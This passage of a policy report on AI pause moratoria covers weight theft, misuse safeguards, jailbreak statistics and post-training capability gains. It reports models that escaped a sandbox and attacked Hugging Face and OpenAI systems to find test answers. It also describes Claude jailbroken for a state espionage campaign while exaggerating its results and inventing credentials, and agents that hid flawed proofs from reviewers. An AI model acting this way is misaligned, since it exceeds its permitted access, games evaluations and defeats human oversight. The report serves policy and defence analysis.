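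Brown and colleagues tried three other defences that change the weights. Training a model to resist compression made a compressed copy only 3 to 10 per cent larger. Regularly rearranging the weights, so that pieces copied on different days would not fit together, looked promising until the team found how a thief could partly undo it. The third defence was a hidden watermark that records when and where the developer stored a copy. It required few resources and survived further training, although the team did not test whether a thief could remove it deliberately. A watermark can help investigators trace a leaked file to the weak point it came from, but only after someone else has the model.

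### Securing what researchers know

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's framework to *algorithmic insights*, the methods and know-how behind better models, and found them harder to protect than weights. Weights are a definite set of files, but an insight may exist in code, in documents and in the heads of everyone who has worked with it. Some insights are short enough to leak through a single overheard call. The researchers' examples include the idea behind the transformer, the design that most modern language models use.

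They list 44 ways for insights to leak, and the experts they consulted thought every class of attacker could feasibly exploit many of those involving people, such as careless conversation. The main defence is to divide knowledge so that few people know the whole of an important method. At the higher security levels, this can mean restricting researchers' travel and whom they talk to, which disrupts daily work more than guarding files does.

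Anyone with enough chips can use stolen weights immediately. A stolen method is useful only to someone who can train or modify models, but that person can use it repeatedly. A worldwide pause on large training runs would make stolen methods less useful to those who obey it, but they would remain valuable to a covert project with limited computing power. Locking up the weights protects only part of what a violator would want, because researchers take what they know with them when they leave.

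### Leaks, thefts and the July 2026 test

Models have leaked before. Meta's Llama appeared online without permission in March 2023, and in January 2024 the head of Mistral, a French AI company, confirmed the leak of a model that performed nearly as well as GPT-4. RAND considers at least one of these models, and arguably both, to have been among the most capable of its time. Neither was catastrophically dangerous, but nobody could recall the files once they were public.

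Other cases involve secrets rather than weights. Thiergart cites an engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip design from Google, which many regard as a leader in security. RAND's examples include the theft of source code from Microsoft in 2022 and breaches at US intelligence agencies. These organisations spent heavily on security, and an AI company with fewer resources and a younger security team shouldn't expect to do better.

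A model that can break through the barriers around it can also get its own weights out, or someone else's. In the July 2026 test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI confined GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly capable internal model to a *sandbox*, an environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), the sandbox's one remaining connection was to a server for fetching software packages. The models got out through a previously unknown flaw in that server and went to Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

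Help Net Security reports that the models took three partial datasets of benchmark solutions from Hugging Face, not weights. But the models had also attacked OpenAI's own research systems, and the list of files taken from Hugging Face doesn't show whether any weights left OpenAI. The sandbox failed at the one connection its designers had left open, which supports the SL5 draft's decision to allow no outside connections. The draft mentions that a model might try to copy itself out, but so far it has no measures specifically against this.

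### How the risk adds up

Once someone has a copy of the weights, they can make more, so a single theft is enough to end the holder's control. What matters is therefore the chance of at least one theft during the whole pause. Let *p* be the chance that a given holder loses the weights in a given year. A holder is any organisation that keeps a copy, such as a developer, a cloud company or a government agency. Suppose that *m* holders keep the weights for *n* years and that a theft in one place and year doesn't affect the chance of another. One holder gets through one year safely with probability 1 − *p*. For the weights to stay safe, this has to happen *nm* times in a row, so the chance of at least one theft is

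1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nm*)

| Holders and years | *p* = 2% | *p* = 5% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 holder, 1 year | 2% | 5% | 20% |
| 1 holder, 5 years | 10% | 23% | 67% |
| 1 holder, 10 years | 18% | 40% | 89% |
| 4 holders, 1 year | 8% | 19% | 59% |
| 4 holders, 5 years | 33% | 64% | 99% |
| 4 holders, 10 years | 55% | 87% | more than 99.9% |

All three rates are illustrative. RAND's feasibility scores can't be used to estimate real ones, because they rate a single operation against an average technology company with SL1 defences, and a valuable target may face many operations a year. Holding risk also differs from the risk of theft, because whether a theft leads to catastrophe depends on what the thief does next, and some of the dangers don't involve theft.

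Still, the table shows that a small annual risk adds up quickly. If each holder has a 5 per cent chance of losing a copy each year, at least one of four holders is more likely than not to have lost one within three and a half years. Extra holders and extra years have the same effect in the formula, so cutting the number of holders from four to one reduces the risk as much as cutting a four-year pause to one year.

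The risks of theft at different holders are probably not independent, because holders buy the same chips and use much of the same software, so one flaw could expose several of them at once. If each holder's annual risk stays the same, this overlap makes it less likely that any theft happens, because thefts cluster. For four holders that each face a 5 per cent risk a year, the chance of at least one theft over five years is 64 per cent if the risks are independent. If all four are always robbed together, it is 23 per cent, the same as for one holder. But the consequences may be worse, because if each holder has a different dangerous model, the thief could get all of them in one operation.

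Uncertainty about the defences also correlates the holders' risks. Suppose a security level is equally likely to work perfectly or to leave each holder with a 10 per cent risk of theft every year. The average annual risk is still 5 per cent, but the chance of a theft from four holders over five years is now 44 per cent. That is the average of no risk if the defences work and an 88 per cent risk if they don't. Because RAND's experts were so far apart on the highest security levels, this probably describes a government's situation better than a single known rate does.

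The formula also assumes that every holder is equally secure. If three holders each face a 1 per cent annual risk and a fourth faces 20 per cent, the combined risk is 22 per cent a year. Taking the weights away from the fourth holder would reduce it to 3 per cent, if others could verify that it had kept no copy. Eliminating the risk at the other three would reduce it only to 20 per cent.

### Does a pause make defence easier?

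There is a good argument that a pause makes strict isolation of model weights more practical. Developers avoid such isolation largely because it slows their research. Thiergart said in 2025 that dividing up information as strictly as most US government programmes do would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for companies that need to keep innovating. A company that has stopped developing new models can accept that loss of productivity more easily. For example, the SL5 draft's rule that an enclave must stay in one building could make it impossible to train a model across several sites, but this is not a drawback if nobody is training.

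Defenders would also be protecting a system that no longer changes. They could gather the weights in one place, remove spare copies, check the remaining software and then leave it alone. RAND's higher security levels depend on making systems small enough for people to inspect, which is much easier when researchers are not changing them every week. If the pause also stops the holder from serving customers, the holder can set a very low output limit, as in the example with 200 researchers.

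But a pause doesn't remove all the drawbacks of isolation. Supporters often want a pause so that researchers have time to make AI safer, and some of that work needs direct access to the weights. The SL5 draft places interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model, within the enclaves, where it bans interactive coding. Strict isolation would slow some of the research the pause was meant to allow. Attackers also benefit from a fixed target. They have longer to study it, and they have more to gain because a stolen model keeps its value.

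The lead time for SL5 is a bigger problem, because the risk continues while the holder builds the facility. Suppose, again using illustrative rates, that the pause lasts five years and a single holder faces an annual risk of 20 per cent until its SL5 facility opens and 2 per cent afterwards.

| When the SL5 facility opens | Chance of theft over five years |
|---|---|
| On the first day | 10% |
| After six months | 18% |
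| After two years | 40% |
| Never | 67% |

The six-month row matches the Task Force's goal for a company that has prepared in advance. A company that starts from nothing might need two years or more, and in the two-year row nearly all of the risk comes before the facility opens. An early pause would let a developer build the facility before it had a dangerous model to guard. The developer could also do this without waiting for a pause, if it were willing to pay for something it might not need for years.

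A state that is willing to stop using a model could probably move its weights to encrypted drives in an existing government vault within weeks, because this needs no new data centre or special AI chips. Most of the slow SL5 requirements exist so that people can keep running the model on thousands of chips, so the SL5 lead time applies mainly to dangerous models that remain in use. A state that stored the weights would still have to trust the guards and key-holders, and nobody could study the model in the meantime.

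A vault, a new facility or any other later improvement in security can't undo a theft that has already happened. If the annual risk of theft is 20 per cent, a dangerous model that has existed for six months when a late pause begins has an 11 per cent chance of having already been stolen. The developer might not know, since skilled intruders often go unnoticed for years. An intruder who is still in the network could also copy the weights while staff prepare to move them.

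## Misuse of models that stay in service

If a moratorium bans only training, developers can still sell access to dangerous models, so someone who wants to misuse one may not need to steal it. Because the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can refuse requests, close accounts or switch the model off, which it can't do with a stolen copy. The risk depends on how well these controls work against people who have years to get around them.

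### How developers limit misuse

No single safeguard is reliable, so developers use several at once and hope one will catch what another misses. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a scientific review with advisers from 30 countries, calls this *defence in depth*. A *jailbreak* is a technique that gets past a model's safeguards.

| Safeguard | How it works | What it can miss |
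|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Before release, the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests | Requests unlike those in training, since the ability is still in the weights |
| Classifiers | Smaller AI models check requests and answers, and block those that look dangerous | Disguised requests, and harmless-looking parts of a harmful project |
| Account monitoring | Staff and software look for suspicious patterns over many conversations | Whatever the model did before anyone noticed |
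| Identity checks | Customers prove who they are, so a banned user can't simply return | False papers, front companies and hijacked accounts |
| Vetted access | Only organisations that the developer has examined can use the riskiest abilities | A dishonest employee or an intruder at an approved organisation |

A classifier often can't tell what a user intends. A programmer who asks a model to find security flaws may want to fix them, but an attacker could send the same request. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic therefore blocks some requests that are probably harmless. Because of this *safety margin*, someone who gets slightly past the classifier usually receives only harmless answers. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that it would frustrate people doing legitimate work.

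Layered safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose that refusal training, a classifier and account monitoring each miss one harmful request in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one request in 1,000 gets past all three. If all three miss the same disguised requests, one in ten gets through. Even with independent mistakes, someone who could make 1,000 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, so developers also need to cut off people who keep trying.

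### How well the safeguards hold

Tests suggest that attackers are more likely to succeed if they keep trying. Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when given ten tries, although developers' own figures showed some improvement between April 2024 and July 2025. In one study, members of the public found more than 60,000 successful attacks. If each try has the same independent chance of success, a 50 per cent chance over ten tries means about 7 per cent per try and 97 per cent over 50 tries.

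These tests cover many kinds of unwanted behaviour, and developers protect the most dangerous subjects more carefully. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found *universal* jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find one for the biological safeguards of one model, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Safeguards that take experts seven hours to break are a serious obstacle for a lone novice, but a state could easily get past them.

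By the end of June 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It said researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Still, Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and a pause of several years would test the safeguards for much longer than a few weeks of public use.

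### Misuse on record

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes how a hacking group used Claude Code, the company's public programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks and government agencies, and the group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and believed that the Chinese state sponsored it. The company estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work, and that people made only a few decisions in each campaign.

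Refusal training failed in this case because the group persuaded Claude that it was helping with legitimate security testing. Monitoring detected the activity in mid-September, too late for the victims of the successful break-ins, and Anthropic spent about ten days investigating, closing accounts as it found them. Claude also hindered the attackers by exaggerating its findings and inventing login details that didn't work, which a better model might not do. All these figures come from Anthropic, but the case shows that a capable state group may prefer to rent a model, so developers can't assume that their public service attracts only amateurs.

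The evidence on biology is more reassuring, but it concerns weaker models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models or ordinary internet resources. The participants then attempted a set of harmless laboratory tasks that resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent (four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent (five people) in the other group.

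The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though this could have been chance. With so few successes, a trial of this size would miss even a doubling of the success rate more often than not. The results make it unlikely that those models help novices a great deal, but they don't rule out a moderate benefit.

We also can't use the trial to judge the models of 2026, because its participants worked in the summer of 2025 with the models of that time. If a pause had begun then, those models would have stayed in service and the result would have been mildly good news. If a pause began in late 2026, the models in service would include Mythos 5, which Anthropic thought could help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. We could learn little about such attackers from a trial with novices anyway. By October 2026, no comparable laboratory trial of that year's models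 had appeared.

### Attackers and defenders over a long pause

Developers normally replace a model within months, and some jailbreaks stop working on its successor. During a pause, people could study the same model for years. They could share or sell what they learned, so a technique that took an expert weeks to find might reach someone who couldn't have found it.

Anthropic and its partners propose four questions for judging how serious a jailbreak is: how much it adds to what other tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to obtain. If the model stays unchanged, a jailbreak would tend to become easier to use and obtain as people refined and shared it. It would normally also add less to what other tools can do as weaker models caught up, but a pause that binds those models' developers would delay this.

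Defenders would also learn during a pause. A training-only moratorium would freeze the model's weights but could still allow the developer to retrain the much smaller classifiers that safeguard it. In June 2026, Anthropic took less than three weeks to build a classifier that blocked a newly reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, although it also flagged a larger number of harmless coding requests. Bengio and colleagues note that fast releases make it hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions. During a pause, testers could keep examining the same system, and their findings would still be useful a year later.

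Some pause rules could accidentally prevent companies from improving their safeguards against misuse. AI Futures Project suggests that companies under a limit on research computing should agree not to train on customer data or other records from serving customers, so that they can't improve their models in secret. But records of attempted misuse are among the best material for training a classifier to detect it. A sensible moratorium would exempt training for safeguards and have auditors check that companies use the data for nothing else.

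How quickly the developer learns of a jailbreak may matter more than how quickly it responds. Suppose attackers find a serious jailbreak every six months, or ten in a five-year pause. If the developer learns of each one immediately and fixes it in two weeks, the model is exposed for 20 weeks in total. If attackers use each one secretly for three months before the developer fixes it, the model is exposed for 30 months, half the pause. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why Anthropic is inviting outside researchers to report jailbreaks and plans to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

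Even when a fix stops further help, the rest of society has to deal with the help that users have already received. If a model has explained how to overcome a problem with a pathogen, the user still has the explanation after the developer closes the account. An attacker who has used the model to find a software flaw can exploit it until the owners of the affected software repair it.

### The adaptation buffer

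Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that society should prepare for dangerous abilities to spread. She observes that the cost of training the very best model keeps rising, while the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. An ability that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later. A government that tried to keep such an ability from everyone forever would have to watch more and more people and machines, with less and less success.

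Toner calls the time before an ability spreads an *adaptation buffer*. It begins when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do, and ends when models with that ability are widely available. In that time, a government could help operators of power grids and water systems rework their security, put the best models into defensive software, and plan for recovery from large attacks. Against pathogens, it could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, improve disease monitoring, and invest in vaccines. Toner offers these as examples rather than expert recommendations.

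In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI ability at a given level of spread. They add that controlling which models exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

According to Toner, predicting dangerous abilities earlier or delaying their spread for a limited time would lengthen the buffer. A pause that also binds the developers of open models can delay that spread, for the same reason that it prolongs a thief's advantage from a stolen model.

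But this buffer works only if attackers can't use the dangerous model. If the developer sells it to the public, anyone who can get past the safeguards can already use its dangerous abilities, so the buffer no longer delays them. Less capable attackers still have to wait for someone to share a jailbreak or for an equivalent model without safeguards. A training-only moratorium therefore gives defenders more time against amateurs than against states. For other attackers, the extra time depends on how long the safeguards hold.

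If a government can foresee a danger and pauses before any model poses it, defenders could use the whole pause to prepare while no attacker has the dangerous capability. They would have to prepare without the model's help, which hardly matters for stockpiling masks or screening DNA orders but does matter for software, where the model's skill would also be useful for defense. This preparation time is therefore a stronger argument for an early pause in biology than in cybersecurity.

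Extra time helps only if people use it. Toner warns that the changes may be very hard to make, or that new techniques may suddenly make models already in wide use much better at hacking. She is also much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because societies have long experience with dangerous tools but no experience with machines more capable than people.

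### Full service, vetted access and withdrawal

A government that wanted to reduce the risk from models in service would have three broad choices, which it could also combine.

| Remedy | Who can use the dangerous ability | Main remaining risk | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full service with safeguards | The public, except where the safeguards work | Jailbreaks, with a very large number of people able to try | Legitimate requests refused |
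| Vetted access only | Approved organisations | Misuse, accidents or break-ins at those organisations | Other defenders go without |
| Withdrawal | No outside customer | Theft, and use by the developer's own staff | Defensive and ordinary uses stop |

Anthropic has combined safeguards with restricted access. On June 9, 2026, it released one underlying model as two products. It put Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, on general sale and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Requests that Fable 5's classifiers block go to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The public can therefore use most of the newer model's abilities, and selected defenders can also use the riskiest ones.

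OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level in cyber. The version it began releasing in September 2026 refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. The company plans to widen this group and relax the restrictions over time. During a pause, no stronger model would come out and make Astra's abilities ordinary, so to justify relaxing the restrictions, OpenAI would need evidence that its safeguards or the world's software had improved.

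Vetted access greatly reduces the number of people who can try to misuse a model, but the risk grows with the number of approved organisations. If, for illustration, each of 50 organisations had an independent 1 per cent chance per year of a serious break-in or insider misuse, the chance of at least one such incident would be 39 per cent a year. A developer can end this kind of misuse by closing the account, unless the intruder has also stolen the weights.

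Honest users can also cause harm by accident, because the riskiest abilities come with fewer safeguards. OpenAI was running its own test when its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. An organisation with vetted access could have a similar accident, so it would need to confine and monitor the model as well as choose its staff carefully.

Somebody also has to decide which organisations get on the list. Leicht reports in *Locked Down*, an essay on government control of AI, that US officials stopped Anthropic from expanding Glasswing. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of the GPT-5.6 family to vetted partners. Leicht accepts that the security concerns are real, but worries that secret and unpredictable decisions about access will concentrate power in the executive and the intelligence agencies.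 A pause would make a place on the list more valuable, because organisations left out could not expect a comparable public model within a few months. A small hospital or a foreign water company might have to wait years, even though it faced the same attackers as a large US bank.

### The suspension of Fable 5

The clearest test so far of withdrawing models from service was unplanned. Three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

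ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems* reported that Anthropic obeyed the order but disagreed with it, describing the problem as a narrow jailbreak at most. Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If Anthropic is right, the suspension denied attackers very little, because they could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic was defending its own product, but people with access to the other models can check its claim.

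The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Organisations that were using Mythos 5 for defence had therefore lost access for two weeks because of a worry about the public model. Other partners, including foreign ones, were still waiting at the end of June. Members of both parties in Congress asked what legal basis the order had, and a legal technology company sued, according to Lau and colleagues. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reconsider. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic offered federal authorities early access to future models, apparently hoping to prevent another such delay.

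If a developer hasn't built identity checks, restricting a model for some users can mean withdrawing it from everyone. A government that expected to need vetted access during a pause would want developers to set it up in advance. It would also want to be able to stop the public version of a model without stopping the version that defenders use.

Withdrawing a model during a pause would do more good if no other model had the same dangerous ability. Nobody else could lawfully train a replacement, so attackers would have to steal the model or get the ability another way. Defenders would lose a tool but face a smaller threat. They would lose more if a rival state or a criminal already had a comparable model, because attacks could continue while defenders worked with something weaker. Even if nobody else had one, defenders would have less chance to repair old software before the pause ended and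 the ability spread.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues more broadly against drastic measures. It notes that nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy, inspection and even military confrontation, and was at least partly enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium. A model that runs only on its developer's servers is much easier to withdraw, since the company can switch it off in a day. Withdrawal would mainly hurt the model's customers, including programmers, scientists and others whose work has nothing to do with weapons or hacking. During a pause, they could not move to an equally good new model.

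### A legal power to suspend a model

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would give the US Secretary of Commerce explicit power to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill's threshold is 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, which is much lower than the threshold in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If the danger is that a model could help with a weapon, that help must not be otherwise publicly available, so the widespread availability of equivalent models would weaken the case for an order.

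*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary restrict a model without withdrawing it completely. An order could apply only to particular users, purposes or channels of access, or only where certain safeguards were missing, so it could block public use while leaving defenders their access. Unless it stated otherwise, the order would also cover fine-tuned or compressed versions of the model, and new models trained largely on its outputs.

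The power would suit an emergency better than a long pause. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding on the current facts. Keeping a model off the market for five years would take a provisional order, a final order and at least 19 renewals. The Secretary would also have to lift the restrictions once the risk had passed, for example because the developer had improved its safeguards. These limits would protect companies from a repeat of June, when Anthropic couldn't know how long the order would last. They would also give the developer of a dangerous model regular chances to argue for its return to service.

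The bill would make this the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June, the Commerce Department could not have used export controls for that reason, though it might have tried to justify them on other grounds. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. The act covers only systems offered to outside customers, so it would not apply to a model that a company used only internally.

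Neither bill was law at the end of November 2026. In September, the FRONTIER Act was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On November 19, Trahan outlined revisions that would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?*), but a week later she had not published the new text. Democrats won both chambers in that month's elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*) and may prefer to write a stronger bill. If the current Congress doesn't pass the Act before the next one convenes on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

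## Capability gains without new training, and monitoring use

A moratorium that bans only new large training runs still lets people make existing models more capable. They can fine-tune a model, connect it to software tools, give it longer to work on a problem, or run many copies that check one another's work. These methods are called *post-training enhancements* because they improve an existing model without a new large training run. A model that is harmless when a pause begins could therefore become dangerous during it.

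### Early estimates of the gains

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares enhancements by their *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training computation to get the same improvement. An enhancement has a gain of 5 if it improves a model as much as using five times as much training computation would.

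The team calculated gains from other researchers' published results. The table gives one example of each of the five kinds of enhancement they covered.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | More than 20 | About 0.1% | No change |
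| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 | None | 10 times as much |
| Agent software | A program that lets the model plan, try things and learn from its mistakes | More than 10 | None | About 80 times as much |
| Choosing among answers | A second model scores 100 candidate answers and submits the best | More than 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times as much |
| Better data | The model writes coding puzzles and trains on solutions that a program has checked | More than 22 | About 0.04% | No change |

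Most of these gains apply only to certain tasks, such as mathematics or coding. Researchers also tend to publish tests that show their methods at their best, and a large gain can mean that more training would hardly have helped on that test. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure and expected diminishing returns from combining enhancements. Before releasing models, developers now train them to reason step by step, so the models that a pause would freeze already include some of these gains.

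However, researchers have kept finding new enhancements. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that enhancements improve efficiency about threefold a year. At that rate, the enhancements found during a three-year pause would improve a model as much as 27 times more training computation would. The rate would probably be lower for a frozen model, because larger models often benefit more from enhancements and nobody would be training larger ones.

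It also matters whether an enhancement brings out an ability the model already has or adds a new one. According to *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), fine-tuning on good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself. Reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its original behaviour may only strengthen what is already there. Thorough testing before a pause could reveal most of a model's existing abilities, but not those that someone teaches it later.

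### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent evidence comes from cybersecurity, where it is usually obvious whether an attack has worked. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested how much an attacker could improve an open model with eight GPU-hours, or one hour on an eight-GPU server. They tried repeated attempts, more steps per attempt, better prompts, fine-tuning on the model's own successes, and redesigned agent software. On a set of hacking puzzles from a high-school competition, they raised the success rate by more than 40 per cent relative to the baseline, without outside knowledge or a stronger model.

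These puzzles are much easier than real attacks, and the gains from extra attempts and steps diminished. Attackers also can't always keep trying, because a real system may lock an account after several failed logins. But eight GPU-hours is so little computation that no limit on large training runs would prevent this kind of improvement.

Letting a model run for longer, known as inference scaling, has produced large gains on harder tests. Testers measure the length of a run in *tokens*, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers simulated attacks by seven models, dating from August 2024 to February 2026, on a corporate network and an industrial control system. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and the person running the model needed no particular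 technical skill. One simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and AISI found that no model could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, the most that AISI allowed.

According to AISI, each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by roughly the same amount, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many tokens as the one before. AISI warns that it ran too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely. The news site The Decoder reports that, in AISI's data, models use millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour and billions on one that takes a week. A criminal group could afford to run a small cluster that processes 5,000 tokens a second, which would get through 100 million tokens in less than six hours and a billion in a little over two days.

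Extra computation helped most when the model could check its own work, for example by running code, and made little difference when feedback was slow or missing. A paused model would therefore probably improve more at hacking than at designing a pathogen, where a test may take days in a laboratory.

Longer runs don't help every model equally. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed ten models through 71 long research and engineering tasks. The average score rose from 38.3 to 44.9 out of 100 between the early and final stages of the runs, but the share of models still improving on a task fell from 83 to 48 per cent. Models with similar early scores sometimes finished with very different ones. A tester who stops after a few hours might therefore judge two models equally safe when one of them would improve much more in a longer run.

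A developer can also divide a problem among many copies of a model. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a coordinating agent assigns lines of research to groups of other agents, and reviewer agents check the results. In a blind test by Epoch AI, the system solved 48 per cent of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which many of the agents run on, scored 19 per cent by itself.

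The comparison was unequal because the system had no token limit, had better tools and could call on Gemini Deep Think, a separate reasoning system. Agents that couldn't repair a flawed proof also sometimes revised it until the reviewers no longer detected the error. Even so, the developers more than doubled the score without training a new base model.

### When a paused model does AI research

A company barred from training a better model could still use thousands of copies of an existing one to look for better algorithms. The copies could write code and test ideas in training runs small enough to stay under the limit. The company could immediately use any better agent software they found to improve the existing model. Better training methods would reduce the computation needed to build a dangerous successor.

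Barnett thinks governments would need to restrict some AI research in any pause longer than a few months, perhaps by tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. He expects this to be much less effective once models can do the research. A government can interview a few thousand people, but it would learn little from interviewing the manager of a data centre where copies of a model were doing the same work.

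In August 2026, IFP, a US think tank, reviewed good evidence that models can do parts of this research. In one project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97 per cent improvement, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. Anthropic has also found that its models beat people at speeding up AI training when both have the same deadline. METR, which measures AI abilities, made a simple forecast that models will do more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032.

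In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work. The figure is less certain than it looks because Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings.

The evidence that this makes AI improve faster is much weaker. Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration. According to IFP, Anthropic's tests suggest that its Mythos models improved faster than the earlier trend, but independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the bottleneck because Claude was producing code faster than people could check it.

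A model can lead a quarter of the work without doubling the overall pace. If this 26 per cent of the work used to take 26 per cent of the time and now took none, the whole process would be only 1.35 times as fast, because the rest would take as long as before. Even if models worked instantly, they would have to do at least half the work to double the pace. If they did 90 per cent of it instantly, research could go ten times as fast, unless something else, such as a shortage of chips, held it back. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall caused by chip or energy shortages possible but unlikely.

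A pause could make automated research either easier or harder. A company would have spare chips to run more copies of its models, and its engineers would have more time to review the results, but nobody could test an idea in a full-size training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) explains that the benefit of a better algorithm can depend on how much computation the developer uses, so success in a small experiment doesn't guarantee success in a large one. Paused models could steadily undermine a training limit if most important discoveries show up in small experiments; otherwise, the limit would slow the research too. Anthropic's figures don't show which is the case, because its researchers could run large experiments throughout.

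### What a moratorium has to watch

If existing models are harmless and would stay harmless after enhancement, governments can concentrate on large training runs. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose such a system in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. It would combine hardware limits on the amount of computation, licences that chips need to keep working, and a global register of chips. An expert panel would revise the limit as training became more efficient. They acknowledge that some of the hardware isn't ready, but the whole system targets a fairly small number of large facilities.

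PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* proposes a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations for training a general model. The group admits that it can't be certain this threshold is safe, partly because people may find better ways to run smaller models.

Davidson and colleagues suggest leaving a *safety buffer* by acting while a model is still some way below the level of ability that causes concern. They also recommend testing a model with the best enhancements available and treating the result as a minimum estimate of its ability. Suppose, for illustration, that enhancements made during a pause could improve a model as much as 30 times more training computation would. To keep every existing model harmless, a government would have to start the pause before the largest models had used more than a thirtieth of the computation needed to train a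 dangerous one.

A government could also regulate some enhancements directly. Wei and colleagues point to SB 1047, a Californian bill vetoed by the governor, which would have covered versions of a model fine-tuned with less than a set amount of computation. Such a rule could apply to fine-tuning, but prompts and agent software involve no training, so inspectors could detect them only by looking at how people run the model. Once an existing model is dangerous, or close enough that better software could make it so, governments have to monitor inference as well as training.

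### Detecting forbidden work

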